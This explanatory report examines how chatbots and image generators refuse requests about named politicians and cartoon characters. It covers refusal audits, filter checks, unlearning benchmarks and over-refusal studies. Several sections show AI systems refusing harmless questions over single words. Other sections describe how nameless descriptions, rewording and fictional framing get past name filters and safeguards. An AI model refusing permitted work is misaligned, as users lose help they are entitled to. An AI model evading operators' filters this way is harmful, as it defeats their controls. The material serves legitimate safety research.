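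In the larger study, Noels and colleagues selected 2,371 political figures, each with a Wikipedia article in all six official languages of the United Nations. They asked 14 models to "Tell me about" each figure in each of those languages the model supported, and collected 156,486 replies. A separate language model compared each reply with the person's Wikipedia summary and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal. It also counted deflections, replies that only pointed to another source, as refusals.

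Only 3.3% of the replies were refusals, or roughly 5,200, but a few products and subjects accounted for far more than their share:

- The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia.
- DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese companies, refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others.
- Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.
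- Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages.

Several companies seem to have been most careful about politicians in their home country. This could be political censorship, or caution about defamation or elections in the market where a company has most of its users. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats refusals as censorship only when they result from the political sensitivity of the question, not from safety rules or missing knowledge. To distinguish censorship from other refusals, a tester has to ask the same kind of question about a less politically sensitive person, as Urman and Makhortykh did.

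Noels and colleagues counted some responses as refusals that weren't attempts to avoid a subject. Asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that there were two prominent people of that name, an Irish revolutionary leader and an American astronaut. The evaluating model marked this as a refusal, although it was a sensible answer to an ambiguous question. In another case, the question misspelled the surname of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, and the French model Mistral replied that it could rely only on its training data. It may not have recognised her. Because the overall refusal rate was only 3.3%, a modest number of such errors could noticeably change a single model's rate.

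Every question in the study named the politician, so the results show how often naming them led to a refusal, but not whether describing them instead would have got an answer.

### Answers that leave something out

A model can also avoid a sensitive matter without refusing. Noels and colleagues looked for such omissions by checking each description against three lists of norms, covering human rights, the UN's development goals and international crimes. For each person and norm, a language model recorded whether the description presented the person as having advanced or harmed that norm. The researchers counted an omission when a model left out a point that at least 80% of the models with valid descriptions had mentioned.

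The models agreed that, according to the descriptions, 310 people from a group of developed countries had been involved in at least one of the listed crimes. GPT-4o left out such involvement for 9% of them. Wenxiaoyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but had a high omission rate. An auditor who counted only refusals would have rated it among the more open Chinese products.

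The evidence for omissions is weaker than the evidence for refusals. The researchers used agreement among the models as a proxy for the truth, and most of the models were Western. The 80% agreement threshold was also hard to reach for some groups. Only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any crime on which enough models agreed, so a single omission changes the group's rate by 11 percentage points. The researchers also didn't adjust for length, and the three models that left out most (Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude) wrote shorter answers, which have less room for detail.

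### Yandex's two assistants

In Noels and colleagues' study, YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, but a test published in 2026 found almost the opposite for Yandex's assistant Alice. In the Kyiv Independent, the test's author describes asking six models about seven well-documented facts of Russia's war against Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Alice refused 86% of the questions in English. In Russian it refused none, but 86% of its answers endorsed Kremlin propaganda, according to the European Leadership Network.

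The two results are compatible because one study asked an earlier Yandex model for biographies, while the other asked Alice, a consumer assistant, about the war. One speculative explanation is that Yandex had an approved account of the war but not of every politician, so it had little reason to make Alice refuse questions about the war in Russian. This possibility shows why a single refusal rate for "Yandex" or "Russian chatbots" would be misleading.

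The percentages also sound more exact than they are, because the test had only seven questions and one more could have changed the figures a good deal. The 86% figure is six questions out of seven. The same test found that DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in 29% of its Russian answers, which is two out of seven.

Ihor Samokhodsky's team asked Alice in English whether the massacre of civilians in Bucha had been staged. Samokhodsky told Euronews (2026) that Alice first gave a correct answer, then replaced it with a statement that it could not respond. ChatGPT had done the same with the name "David Mayer", so an output check probably removed Alice's answer too. The European Leadership Network says that the answer was replaced before users saw it, whereas Samokhodsky's account suggests that it was visible at first. In either case, the trigger seems to have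 been the subject or the content of the answer, since the question named a town and an event but no politician.

### DeepSeek's two layers

DeepSeek's refusals can come from its service or from the model's training. A Chinese company has reason to build refusals into both, because Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values".

Noels and colleagues found signs of both in DeepSeek V2.5. It sometimes returned an error instead of a reply, which points to a check in the service. Among other companies' models, only Gemini did the same. But DeepSeek also refused in ordinary text. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, it apologised, said it couldn't answer, and described itself as an AI assistant created by DeepSeek "to be helpful and harmless". The researchers found canned replies only from GigaChat, YandexGPT and, rarely,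 Wenxiaoyan, so they must have classed this one as generated, although it sounds like a stock sentence.

DeepSeek publishes its models for download, so a researcher can also compare the company's service with a local copy.

| DeepSeek's service | Local copy of the same model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | A check or instruction in the service |
| Refuses | Refuses | Training, possibly with a check in the service as well |
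| Answers | Refuses | A different version, different settings or chance |

The second row is harder to interpret. If the model itself declines to discuss Liu Xiaobo, its refusal is enough to explain the result, so the researcher can't tell whether the service would also have blocked discussion of him. The timing of the refusal may help distinguish the two, as it did with ChatGPT and "David Mayer".

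Refusals learned in training remain when another company hosts the model, unlike those added by the original service. R1's political refusals also carried over into models trained on its outputs.

### Testing for fixed text

When a product has no downloadable copy and returns no error code, an auditor has to rely on the wording of its replies. Simple arithmetic shows when the repetition test in Noels and colleagues' study works.

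Suppose a model has five ways of declining and uses each equally often. The chance that ten refusals in a row all have the same wording is

5 × (1/5)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 2 million.

Ten identical refusals would then be strong evidence of fixed text. But if the model uses the same sentence in 90% of its refusals, the chance that all ten use it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the same result would be weak evidence. Some models do behave like this, as GPT-4o's near-template apologies showed. An auditor should therefore check how much the model's refusals vary on subjects that no filter is likely to cover before treating repetition as a sign of a filter.

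The test can also miss stock replies. Alexa had several after its fix, and an operator could rotate dozens or insert the politician's name into each one. Translating a stock reply into six languages also divides its count by six. Noels and colleagues had to choose how many repeats made a refusal canned, and they classed any stock reply with fewer repeats as generated.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (October 2026) used the test outside politics, to check whether suspiciously repetitive behaviour came from a filter. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in which a simulated user disclosed thoughts of suicide. Each chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line. The user declined in up to ten set phrases, and the researchers counted how many times the chatbot kept recommending help.

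Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent, with an average of 9.94 out of ten. It hardly ever offered to continue the conversation and rarely asked whether the user was safe. To check whether a safety filter was inserting a prepared message, Nepal and colleagues looked for duplicates among its 1,492 replies in this part of the test. One was empty, and the other 1,491 were all different.

The user had only ten set phrases, and each drew about 149 replies from Gemini, no two of which matched. This is good evidence against a single fixed reply, which the behaviour alone would have suggested. The model had apparently learned to persist, or at least wrote its own recommendation each time.

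The result is limited because Nepal and colleagues compared whole replies. Their comparison could have missed a prepared paragraph with a phone number in every reply if the surrounding text varied. They also used a developer interface with no system prompt and a setting that encourages varied wording. Google's consumer app may add its own messages, as it did for election questions in 2024.

Empty replies are harder to interpret. Across all 17 chatbots, 407 replies contained no text. Most had used up the permitted length, probably on hidden reasoning. The other 44, including 31 from the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, could be blocked answers or ordinary server faults. Searching for duplicates can't help identify either, because there is no wording to compare.

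## Experiments that remove the name

Most chatbot audits involving political figures don't compare prompts about the same person with and without the name. The clearest comparisons of this kind use pictures of cartoon characters, because anyone can see whether a model has drawn Mario.

### Drawing Mario without "Mario"

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Mario. They picked famous ones because a model was more likely to have seen them in training. They ran most of their tests without any filter on Playground v2.5, an image generator that anyone can download.

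The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to make requests without names in two ways. They told it to describe each character's appearance in about 60 words without using the name. They also had it list 50 keywords for each character, then ranked them by how closely they were tied to the name. One ranking was based on how often a keyword and the name appeared together in LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures of the kind developers use to train image generators.

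To score the pictures, the researchers asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, whether each one contained a copyrighted character and, if so, which. The score is the number of the 50 characters that GPT-4V recognised. Six of the researchers also judged 200 pictures, and GPT-4V agreed with the majority on 82.5% of them. Agreement fell to 69% when the question to GPT-4V named the character to look for.

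| Request | Characters recognised, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Name | 30.3 |
| 50 keywords | 29.7 |
| 20 keywords | 28.0 |
| 60-word description | 21.0 |
| 5 keywords chosen with LAION | 19.7 |
| 10 keywords | 14.0 |

These are averages over repeated runs. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues report about 48%, or 24 characters, for descriptions. Either way, descriptions were enough for the model to draw most of the characters it could draw by name. An input check for the 50 names would have stopped every request in the first row of the table and no others.

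The choice of keywords mattered more than the number, since five chosen with LAION worked better than ten others. For Mario, "videogame" and "plumber" were enough. An operator could hardly blocklist either word, because both are in everyday use.

Misspelling the name was much less effective. With one random letter changed in each name, the model drew only eight of the 50 characters, and with three letters changed, it drew one. A misspelled name gets past a filter that looks for exact matches, but the image generator may not recognise it.

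He and colleagues also tested OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which did have a filter. The filter blocked requests that named the characters, but the model produced close likenesses from some of the 60-word descriptions. The researchers give examples but no rate, so the result doesn't show how often the filter failed.

### Rewriting the request

DALL·E also used a language model to rewrite requests before they reached the image generator. He et al. simulated this with GPT-4, using a modified version of instructions that users had extracted from DALL·E. When the original request was a character's name, rewriting reduced the number of recognisable characters from 30.3 to 14.3.

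The rewritten request for Mario helps explain why rewriting didn't work better. GPT-4 had replaced his name with an indirect description of a middle-aged Italian man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Rewritten requests that still produced a character contained more of that character's top LAION keywords on average (0.67) than those that didn't (0.39).

The researchers then added a negative prompt, which tells an image generator what to avoid. The score fell from 30.3 to 20.7 with the character's name and ten keywords in the negative prompt but no rewriting, and to 4.3 with both defences. The combination worked about as well on three other image generators, but the video generator VideoFusion still produced 11.3 recognisable characters, down from 28.3.

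All those results start from requests that named the character. For requests without the name, He and colleagues tested a negative prompt containing only the name:

| Request | No defence | Name in the negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 60-word description | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| 5 keywords chosen with LAION | 19.7 | 12.3 |
| 20 keywords | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| 50 keywords | 29.7 | 16.0 |

The user still got a picture, and it fitted the general request about as well as before. Someone who asked for a cartoon mouse would still get a mouse, though less often Mickey. This is more useful than a fixed reply, but the operator has to know which character the user is describing before adding that character's name to the negative prompt.

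He et al. assumed that a detector could do this, then tested two possible detectors separately. A language model asked whether a description resembled any copyrighted character caught 93.7% of 200 such descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of 200 ordinary requests, but its yes-or-no answer doesn't supply the name for the negative prompt. A search through a database of character descriptions caught 91.3% and could also identify the matching character.

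### Fourteen image generators in 2026

In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony AI ran a larger comparison that included real celebrities. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* tested 14 generators, three downloadable and 11 commercial, with 1,809 requests for 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. The requests gave a name, a name followed by a description, or only a description or keywords.

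On average across all 14 generators, requests with a name produced a recognisable result about 50% of the time, compared with 27–28% for requests without one. The generators refused 7–8% of the requests without a name. The three downloadable models refused nothing, and Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1% of all requests.

Amazon's two generators and Runway's Gen-4 Image were much stricter. They refused about 80% of requests with a name, and most of the ones they accepted were for logos, so they refused nearly every named character or celebrity. Adding a description after the name did not change the refusal rate, as one would expect from a name filter. Leaving the name out cut the refusal rate by a factor of two to five.

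But those three generators did refuse some descriptions, so a list of names can't have been their only control. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 29% of 30-word descriptions and 42% of 60-word ones. A classifier that checked the request or the finished picture could have caused these refusals. Hoag and colleagues couldn't tell which, because the error code showed only that content moderation had blocked the request.

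On the three strict generators, descriptions without a name produced recognisable results some of the time, about as often as requests that gave the name.

The exact rates are uncertain because the model that judged the pictures was right only 67.7% of the time in a separate test. It also counted any recognisable character, celebrity or logo, even one that wasn't requested. An earlier test of such judges, *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), found that one method recognised 90% of the pictures of Spider-Man, but only 40% of the pictures it labelled as Spider-Man were of him. A judge like this probably makes more mistakes on nameless requests, which produce more vague lookalikes. If so, the true gap between named and nameless requests may be wider than measured.

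The descriptions also varied in quality. A small language model wrote them, and it wrongly gave Wonder Woman golden hair. Better descriptions might have produced more recognisable characters. However, Hoag and colleagues note that an earlier study, which used human judges but covered only six characters, also found that generators drew recognisable characters from descriptions.

Other researchers now use similar pairs of requests to test ways of suppressing characters. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) tests ten characters with three templates that name the character and with descriptions that don't. It averages the results across the types of request, so a low average could come from a method that works well on names and poorly on descriptions. The judge's question also names the character, a practice that made GPT-4V less accurate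 in the 2024 experiments.

### Sora and Gemini

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025. After users made videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu committing crimes, the company blocked copyrighted characters unless the owners had opted in. Just over a week after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that users were struggling to make anything without getting a violation error. Some of these errors were probably false refusals, but we can't tell from complaints how often false refusals happened.

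404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* describes tests in which Sora refused requests that named a game, a cartoon and a real person, but accepted reworded requests for all three. The resulting videos copied the game and the cartoon accurately, but only resembled the person, with much the same hair, glasses and voice. The reporter chose these examples, so they don't show how often rewording worked.

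Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens* that, by March 2026, OpenAI said Sora was checking requests, generated frames and audio transcripts. OpenAI also said it blocked public figures unless they had agreed to appear through a special feature. A check on the frames can catch a character however the user asked for it, but OpenAI's account gives no error rate for these checks.

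Indirect descriptions don't always get through. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reports that Google's Gemini refused both explicit and subtle requests for Disney characters, with a reply about "concerns from third-party content providers". It still drew Shrek, who doesn't belong to Disney. The article doesn't give the number or wording of the subtle requests, so a more determined tester might have found some that worked.

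Gemini was still drawing Disney characters on 23 December, weeks after Disney sent Google a legal demand to stop, so Google seems to have added the block later, probably as a check around the model. This weakens 404 Media's argument that OpenAI could stop such videos only by removing the material from its training data and retraining the model. A check on the finished picture can block many of them, although the model can still produce them if the check fails.

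### Cartoon characters as stand-ins for people

A name filter treats "Mario" and "Ilse Varnholt" alike, so experiments with fictional characters fairly test how easily a description gets past it. They also avoid invading anyone's privacy.

But artists design cartoon characters to be easy to recognise. A red cap, a moustache and blue overalls suggest Mario, while a written description of a real face can fit thousands of people. In Hoag and colleagues' test, celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories but were recognisable far less often than the others. In a sample of 56 requests per subject, the judge recognised something in 40 for Wonder Woman and in 19 for the actor Daniel Craig. The description of Craig mentioned his build, dark hair, blue eyes, strong jaw and beard.

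Vague descriptions may not be the only reason. Hoag and colleagues suggest that developers may also have removed photographs of celebrities from the training data, made the models unlearn their faces, or altered faces in the finished pictures. Any of these would make a celebrity harder to recognise, even when the description is good.

Describing a real person is often easier in text, because a fact such as "the mayor of Dunmarrow in 2018" identifies only Ilse Varnholt, while "a tall woman with grey hair" could be almost anyone. Experiments with pictures may therefore underestimate how often indirect descriptions work in a chatbot for people who are well represented in the model's training data. They may overestimate it for obscure people, because nearly all the characters were famous. Even among the subjects in the Sony test, the more popular ones were recognisable 1.7 times as often as the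 less popular ones, though the judge may have known them better.

The people who write rules for image generators seem aware that a description can identify someone. Under the DALL·E instructions that He and colleagues adapted, the rewriting model must replace "president" with "politician" and "king" with "public figure" so that a title doesn't reveal who the user means. It must also alter a request when the user has misspelled the name. These instructions may not be an exact copy of OpenAI's.

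### Training a model to refuse questions about a person

Image generators can draw a character without having learned any facts about it, whereas a chatbot's answers about a person depend on what it has learned. In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to train a text model to refuse questions about selected people but still answer questions about everyone else. They wanted to protect people who use their legal right to be forgotten.

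They first built a dataset called RETURN. They took the names of real people from an existing set of questions, found their Wikipedia pages, and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each person. After removing faulty entries, they had 2,492 people. They then tested Meta's Llama 3 8B and kept the 466 people for whom it answered at least 80% of the questions correctly, since there is little point in removing information that a model barely has.

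They randomly chose a tenth of the 466 to protect and trained the model as follows:

1. They set aside half of each person's questions for the final test.
2. In the other half, they replaced every answer about a protected person with a refusal that included the name, such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about Ilse Varnholt." GPT-4 helped them write 100 versions.
3. They made extra questions by taking one about somebody else and swapping in a new name. If the new name belonged to a protected person, the answer was a refusal. Otherwise, it was whatever the original model said.
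4. They trained the model to give these answers, with an additional term in the training objective to preserve its behaviour towards people it should still discuss.

Put simply, the training minimises

*L* = −log *p*(refusal | question about a protected person) + *R*

averaged over the training examples. The first term is small when the model is likely to refuse. *R* is the additional term, and the researchers tried two versions. One rewards correct answers about other people, and the other penalises the model when its predictions about them differ from the original model's.

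They measured the result with two scores. If *a* is the model's accuracy before training and *a*′ its accuracy afterwards, the forget score is 100 × (1 − *a*′/*a*) for protected people, and the retain score is 100 × *a*′/*a* for everyone else. A perfect method would score 100 on both.

| Training | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| "I don't know" answers, with a penalty for changed predictions | 96.2 | 52.0 |
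| Refusals with the name, with the same penalty | 93.7 | 67.8 |
| Refusals with the name, with a reward for correct answers about others | 81.1 | 76.3 |
| Refusals with the name, with no additional term | 100.0 | 0.1 |

Including the name in the refusal helped the model distinguish protected people from others. In the third row, accuracy on protected people fell to about 6% of its original level, but accuracy on other people also fell by nearly a third. Many of those lost answers were probably false refusals, which Liu and colleagues had observed with the "I don't know" method. The model's accuracy on general tasks such as reasoning barely changed.

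Liu and colleagues rank the methods by the average of the two scores, which can be misleading. The untrained model in the first row and the model that refused almost everything in the last row both score about 50, although only the untrained model is useful.

The method also did more damage when it protected fewer people. When only 1% of the 466 were protected, the retain score fell to 28.5. The researchers had used no more training examples about other people than about protected people, which left very few about other people. An operator who wanted to protect only Ilse Varnholt would presumably need many more examples about everyone else.

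Liu and colleagues don't report testing questions that leave out the name. They tested new questions about protected people, so the high forget score shows more than memorised refusals. But the training strongly encourages the model to rely on the name, because the name can be the only difference between a question it should refuse and one it should answer. The question "What did the mayor of Dunmarrow do in 2018?" contains nothing that the training directly linked to a refusal.

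The model might still refuse if it works out internally that the question is about Ilse Varnholt, as the experiments on two-step recall suggest it sometimes could. A simple test would be to rewrite the test questions without the names, check that the original model can still answer them, and then ask the trained model.

### Asking about forgotten people in other ways

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to such a test. The benchmark covers 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, ranked by page views, and has 13,131 questions that test whether a model has forgotten them. It includes only questions that Llama 3 8B could originally answer.

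Some questions are direct, and others ask the model to complete a sentence from the person's Wikipedia page. A third group contains nine types of harder questions. Some replace the name with an alias, while "reverse" questions describe the person and ask who it is. Others are multiple-choice, are written in other languages or try in various ways to pressure the model into answering.

Jin and colleagues tried several ways of making Llama 3 forget 100 of these people, one at a time. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in the right order, so lower is better.

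| Method | Direct questions | Nine harder types | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4 | 77.7 | 85.9 |
| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 1.9 | 10.3 | 26.2 |
| Training on "I do not know the answer" | 13.4 | 22.8 | 72.7 |
| Training to make text about the person less likely | 31.6 | 46.7 | 39.1 |
| A newer variant of that training (NPO) | 21.0 | 24.8 | 33.4 |

With every method in the table, the score was higher for the harder questions than for direct questions. The harder-question score combines all nine types, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the name. The four types that recovered the most included reverse questions, which describe a person and ask for the name, but not alias questions. Reverse questions therefore sometimes recovered information that the model no longer gave in reply to direct questions, though the combined score doesn't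 show how often.

The "I do not know" training is close to the method that Liu and colleagues compared with their own. It cut the model's score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on completing sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to decline questions, and this had much less effect when it was given a sentence to complete. Many of those sentences probably included the person's name, so a change of format can also keep a model from refusing, even when the name is present.

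The effects also depended on the model. The same training hardly changed Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, whose score on direct questions fell from 47.4 to 46.6. The instruction that worked well on Llama 3 reduced Phi-3's score only to 34.6.

### Suppressing an answer and removing knowledge

The best score on direct questions, 1.9, came from an instruction in the prompt. The instruction didn't change the model's parameters, so the model must still have had all its knowledge. A low score on direct questions is therefore not proof that a model has forgotten someone, because the model may only have stopped answering questions of that kind. Meta's stock refusal for Robby Starbuck may have had a similar weakness.

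Jin and colleagues also measured how hard text about each person was for the model to predict. If a model has lost its knowledge of someone, accurate text about that person should become harder to predict. The score was 226.7 for the original Llama 3 and 222.7 after the "I do not know" training, so the text had become no harder to predict. Together with the results on incomplete sentences, this is good evidence that the training suppressed answers without removing much knowledge.

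The same training suppressed answers about related subjects. Jin and colleagues wanted a model trained to forget Stephen King to stop saying who wrote *The Shining*, but still know who played the main character in the film. The score on direct questions about these related facts fell from 85.3 to 45.6, while the score on incomplete sentences fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. The model still had most of this knowledge too, but users who asked ordinary questions would have had trouble getting it.

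Methods that alter the model's knowledge more deeply have other drawbacks. One version of training against text about a person made that text far more surprising to the model, but it also made unrelated text more than three times as surprising, which suggests general damage as well as forgetting. The model started to break down when this kind of training was used to remove 30 people at once, whereas the "I do not know" training remained stable with 50.

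A model that stops giving the right answer may give a wrong one instead. Jin and colleagues found that several methods tended to replace correct facts with errors, and one deliberately trained the model to prefer invented descriptions of the person. Such methods would be a poor remedy for someone like Brian Hood, who complained that ChatGPT had made false claims about him.

Researchers still use RWKU to test new methods. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to masked diffusion models, which generate text differently from most chatbots. It tests them without training them on new facts first, so that the experiment concerns people covered in the models' original training. It reports averages over only the first ten people on RWKU's list.

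*RepSelect* (2026) adds a more demanding test of removal. It makes a model forget ten people together, then retrains it on a random half of the passages about them and checks how much it can recall. If the model also recovers facts that appear only in the other half, it had probably kept them in some form. *RepSelect* measures recall mainly with incomplete sentences, but also with direct questions. Neither is designed to test an alias or a description, so a model could pass both tests and still answer a question about "the mayor of Dunmarrow".

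## Controls that judge meaning, and the errors they make

A word list can't connect "the mayor of Dunmarrow" with Ilse Varnholt, but a control that assesses meaning might. Such a control could be a refusal that the model learned in training, or a separate classifier that checks the text. Both catch some questions that a list would miss, but they also refuse harmless ones, often because of a single alarming word, much as CASPR did with "bond".

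### Choosing a threshold

Suppose Dunmarrow's assistant refuses any request that a classifier scores above a threshold. It receives 10,000 requests, 100 of which the operator wants to stop. The classifier detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. The assistant therefore correctly refuses 90 requests, misses 10 and wrongly refuses 198. More than two-thirds of the refused requests are harmless, even though the classifier lets 98% of harmless requests through.

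If the operator lowers the threshold, the product still refuses everything it refused before, plus some requests with lower scores. Misses fall and false refusals rise. Raising the threshold does the opposite. With invented figures for two other settings, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-refusal rate | Correct blocks | Misses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
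| Low | 98% | 10% | 98 | 2 | 990 |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 90 | 10 | 198 |
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 70 | 30 | 20 |

Moving from the middle setting to the low one prevents 8 misses and adds 792 false refusals. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false refusal. An operator might well accept that trade-off for instructions on making a weapon, but probably not for gossip about a harbour.

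As with a name list, the share of refusals that are mistakes also depends on how many requests are in scope. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests are in scope, the middle setting correctly blocks 9 of them and wrongly refuses about 200 others, so 96% of its refusals are mistakes.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used a classifier with a similar weakness. The study examined security rules that developers had written in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, and the classifier looked for rules that matched one of the assistant's built-in controls. It found every match that human annotators accepted, but only 35% of the matches it reported were right. By its count, 16.6% of the rules had a matching control, compared with 4.4% under the annotators' strict standard. Developers were therefore relying on the model itself to follow nearly all their written rules.

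### Harmless questions with alarming words

A trained refusal has no threshold for operators to adjust, but it can make the same two kinds of error. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration. It contains 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types, that use words also found in dangerous requests. Some use a word in a harmless sense, as in "kill a Python process". Others ask about historical events, violence in video games or private details of fictional characters.

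The team also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that a model couldn't do well by answering everything. Team members read the responses and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model refused but also answered.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
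| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Adding a safety prompt made Mistral refuse many more unsafe questions, but also more safe ones. GPT-4 refused more of the unsafe questions and fewer of the safe ones than Mistral did with the prompt, so a better model can reduce both misses and false refusals, which moving a threshold can't do.

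Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to a word instead of its meaning in the sentence. If "kill" appeared almost only in dangerous requests during safety training, the model might learn to refuse any request containing the word. They couldn't check this because Meta hadn't published Llama 2's training data.

A name can have the same effect. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 wouldn't engage with questions that mentioned Hitler. Without that prompt, it readily explained why he invaded Poland. So a model can behave as if it had a name filter even though nobody has written a list of blocked names. In a set of questions about fictional characters' private details, which included one asking for James Bond's social security number, GPT-4 fully refused 52%.

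All these models are old, and some of the questions are contrived. With 25 questions of each type, a single answer changes that type's rate by four percentage points. But the newer *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the same problem, explaining that stronger safety training can make a model refuse more prompts that only look toxic, as well as more that are toxic.

Current models vary widely in what they refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether three Claude models could screen biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the benign sequences. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, but Opus was clearly better at not refusing benign sequences. Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence and let all the toxins through.

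Screening is a protective task, so refusing to screen a sequence isn't clearly a success even when the sequence is a toxin, because the user still doesn't know whether it is dangerous.

### How refusal training creates triggers

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces some false refusals to the wording of the training examples. A typical example pairs a harmful request with a stock apology followed by an explanation. Kim and Kim wanted to know whether the apology or the explanation made models too cautious.

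They started with four small models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with refusals. The requests stayed the same in every version of the training data, but the form of the refusal changed. Another language model then judged how often the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests from two collections and with harmless ones from XSTest and a similar test. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

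| Refusals in the training data | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered, first collection | Harmful requests answered, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Apology only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the harmful act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the apology nearly doubled the share of harmless questions that the model answered, but it also tripled compliance with the second collection of harmful requests. Kim and Kim describe the loss of safety as small, which is fair in percentage points. An operator who cares mainly about refusing harmful requests might still prefer to keep the apology.

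The explanation worked best when it mentioned what the user had asked for. Similarly, including the person's name in refusals helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

A fixed opening can make a model answer fewer harmless questions even if it isn't an apology. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, the share of harmless XSTest questions answered fell from 71% to 44%. Using fifteen different versions of the apology reduced the share less than using one, with 55% answered. A fixed opening seems to give the model an easy pattern to learn, which it can then associate with superficial features of the request.

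In a further experiment, Kim and Kim came close to creating a trigger on purpose. They trained five versions of the model, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version's training data, only requests containing its word were answered with an apology. They then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word. The "shoot" version answered 72% of the harmless questions containing "shoot", while a version trained only on explanations answered 88%.

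The effect is weaker for some words than it first appears. Compliance on "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when the apology was attached to "money", but it also fell to 42% when the apology was attached to any of the other words. So only about six points of the drop, or three questions out of 50, seem specific to "money". The results for "shoot" and "drug" are more convincing. Training can therefore unintentionally reproduce part of the effect of a word list.

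None of the models had more than 80 billion parameters, and commercial developers use far more safety data, so these effects may differ in size in products such as ChatGPT. Developers may already have moved away from stock apologies. Li and colleagues found that 72% of GPT-4o's unexplained refusals were identical, while newer models gave more varied refusals with reasons.

### Rewording and framing

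Rewording a request or presenting it as a hypothetical has changed how often models refuse. A fictional setting can raise or lower the refusal rate. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 XSTest questions about alarming acts in safe settings such as video games. But a model that accepts any request set in a novel is easy to misuse, so Röttger and colleagues think it may be worth refusing some harmless questions about fiction.

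Kim and Kim recently reported that Llama 3.1 8B, with apologies and explanations in its training data, complied with 2% of direct harmful requests. It complied with 21% on average across four collections that include requests worded to get past refusals. Mistral 7B's rate rose from at most 1% on the direct requests to 16% on the four collections. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because the collections contain different requests, some of which may be harder to recognise as harmful in any wording. A controlled test would put each request in both forms.

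Classifiers can make a much larger difference when people have worked hard on the wording of their requests. In a 2025 Anthropic test, Claude's own training stopped only 14% of elaborate attempts to get past its safeguards. Adding classifiers raised that to over 95%.

Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two disguises to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Misspelling Mario's name had a similar drawback. An indirect description of a mayor usually harms the answer much less, since "the mayor of Dunmarrow in 2018" is clear.

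### Classifiers in a commercial product

Anthropic's classifiers mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To build them, Anthropic writes a "constitution" that describes in plain language what to allow and what to block, generates example conversations from it, and trains a classifier on them. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, from 2025, increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%. Its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries and added about 1% to computing costs.

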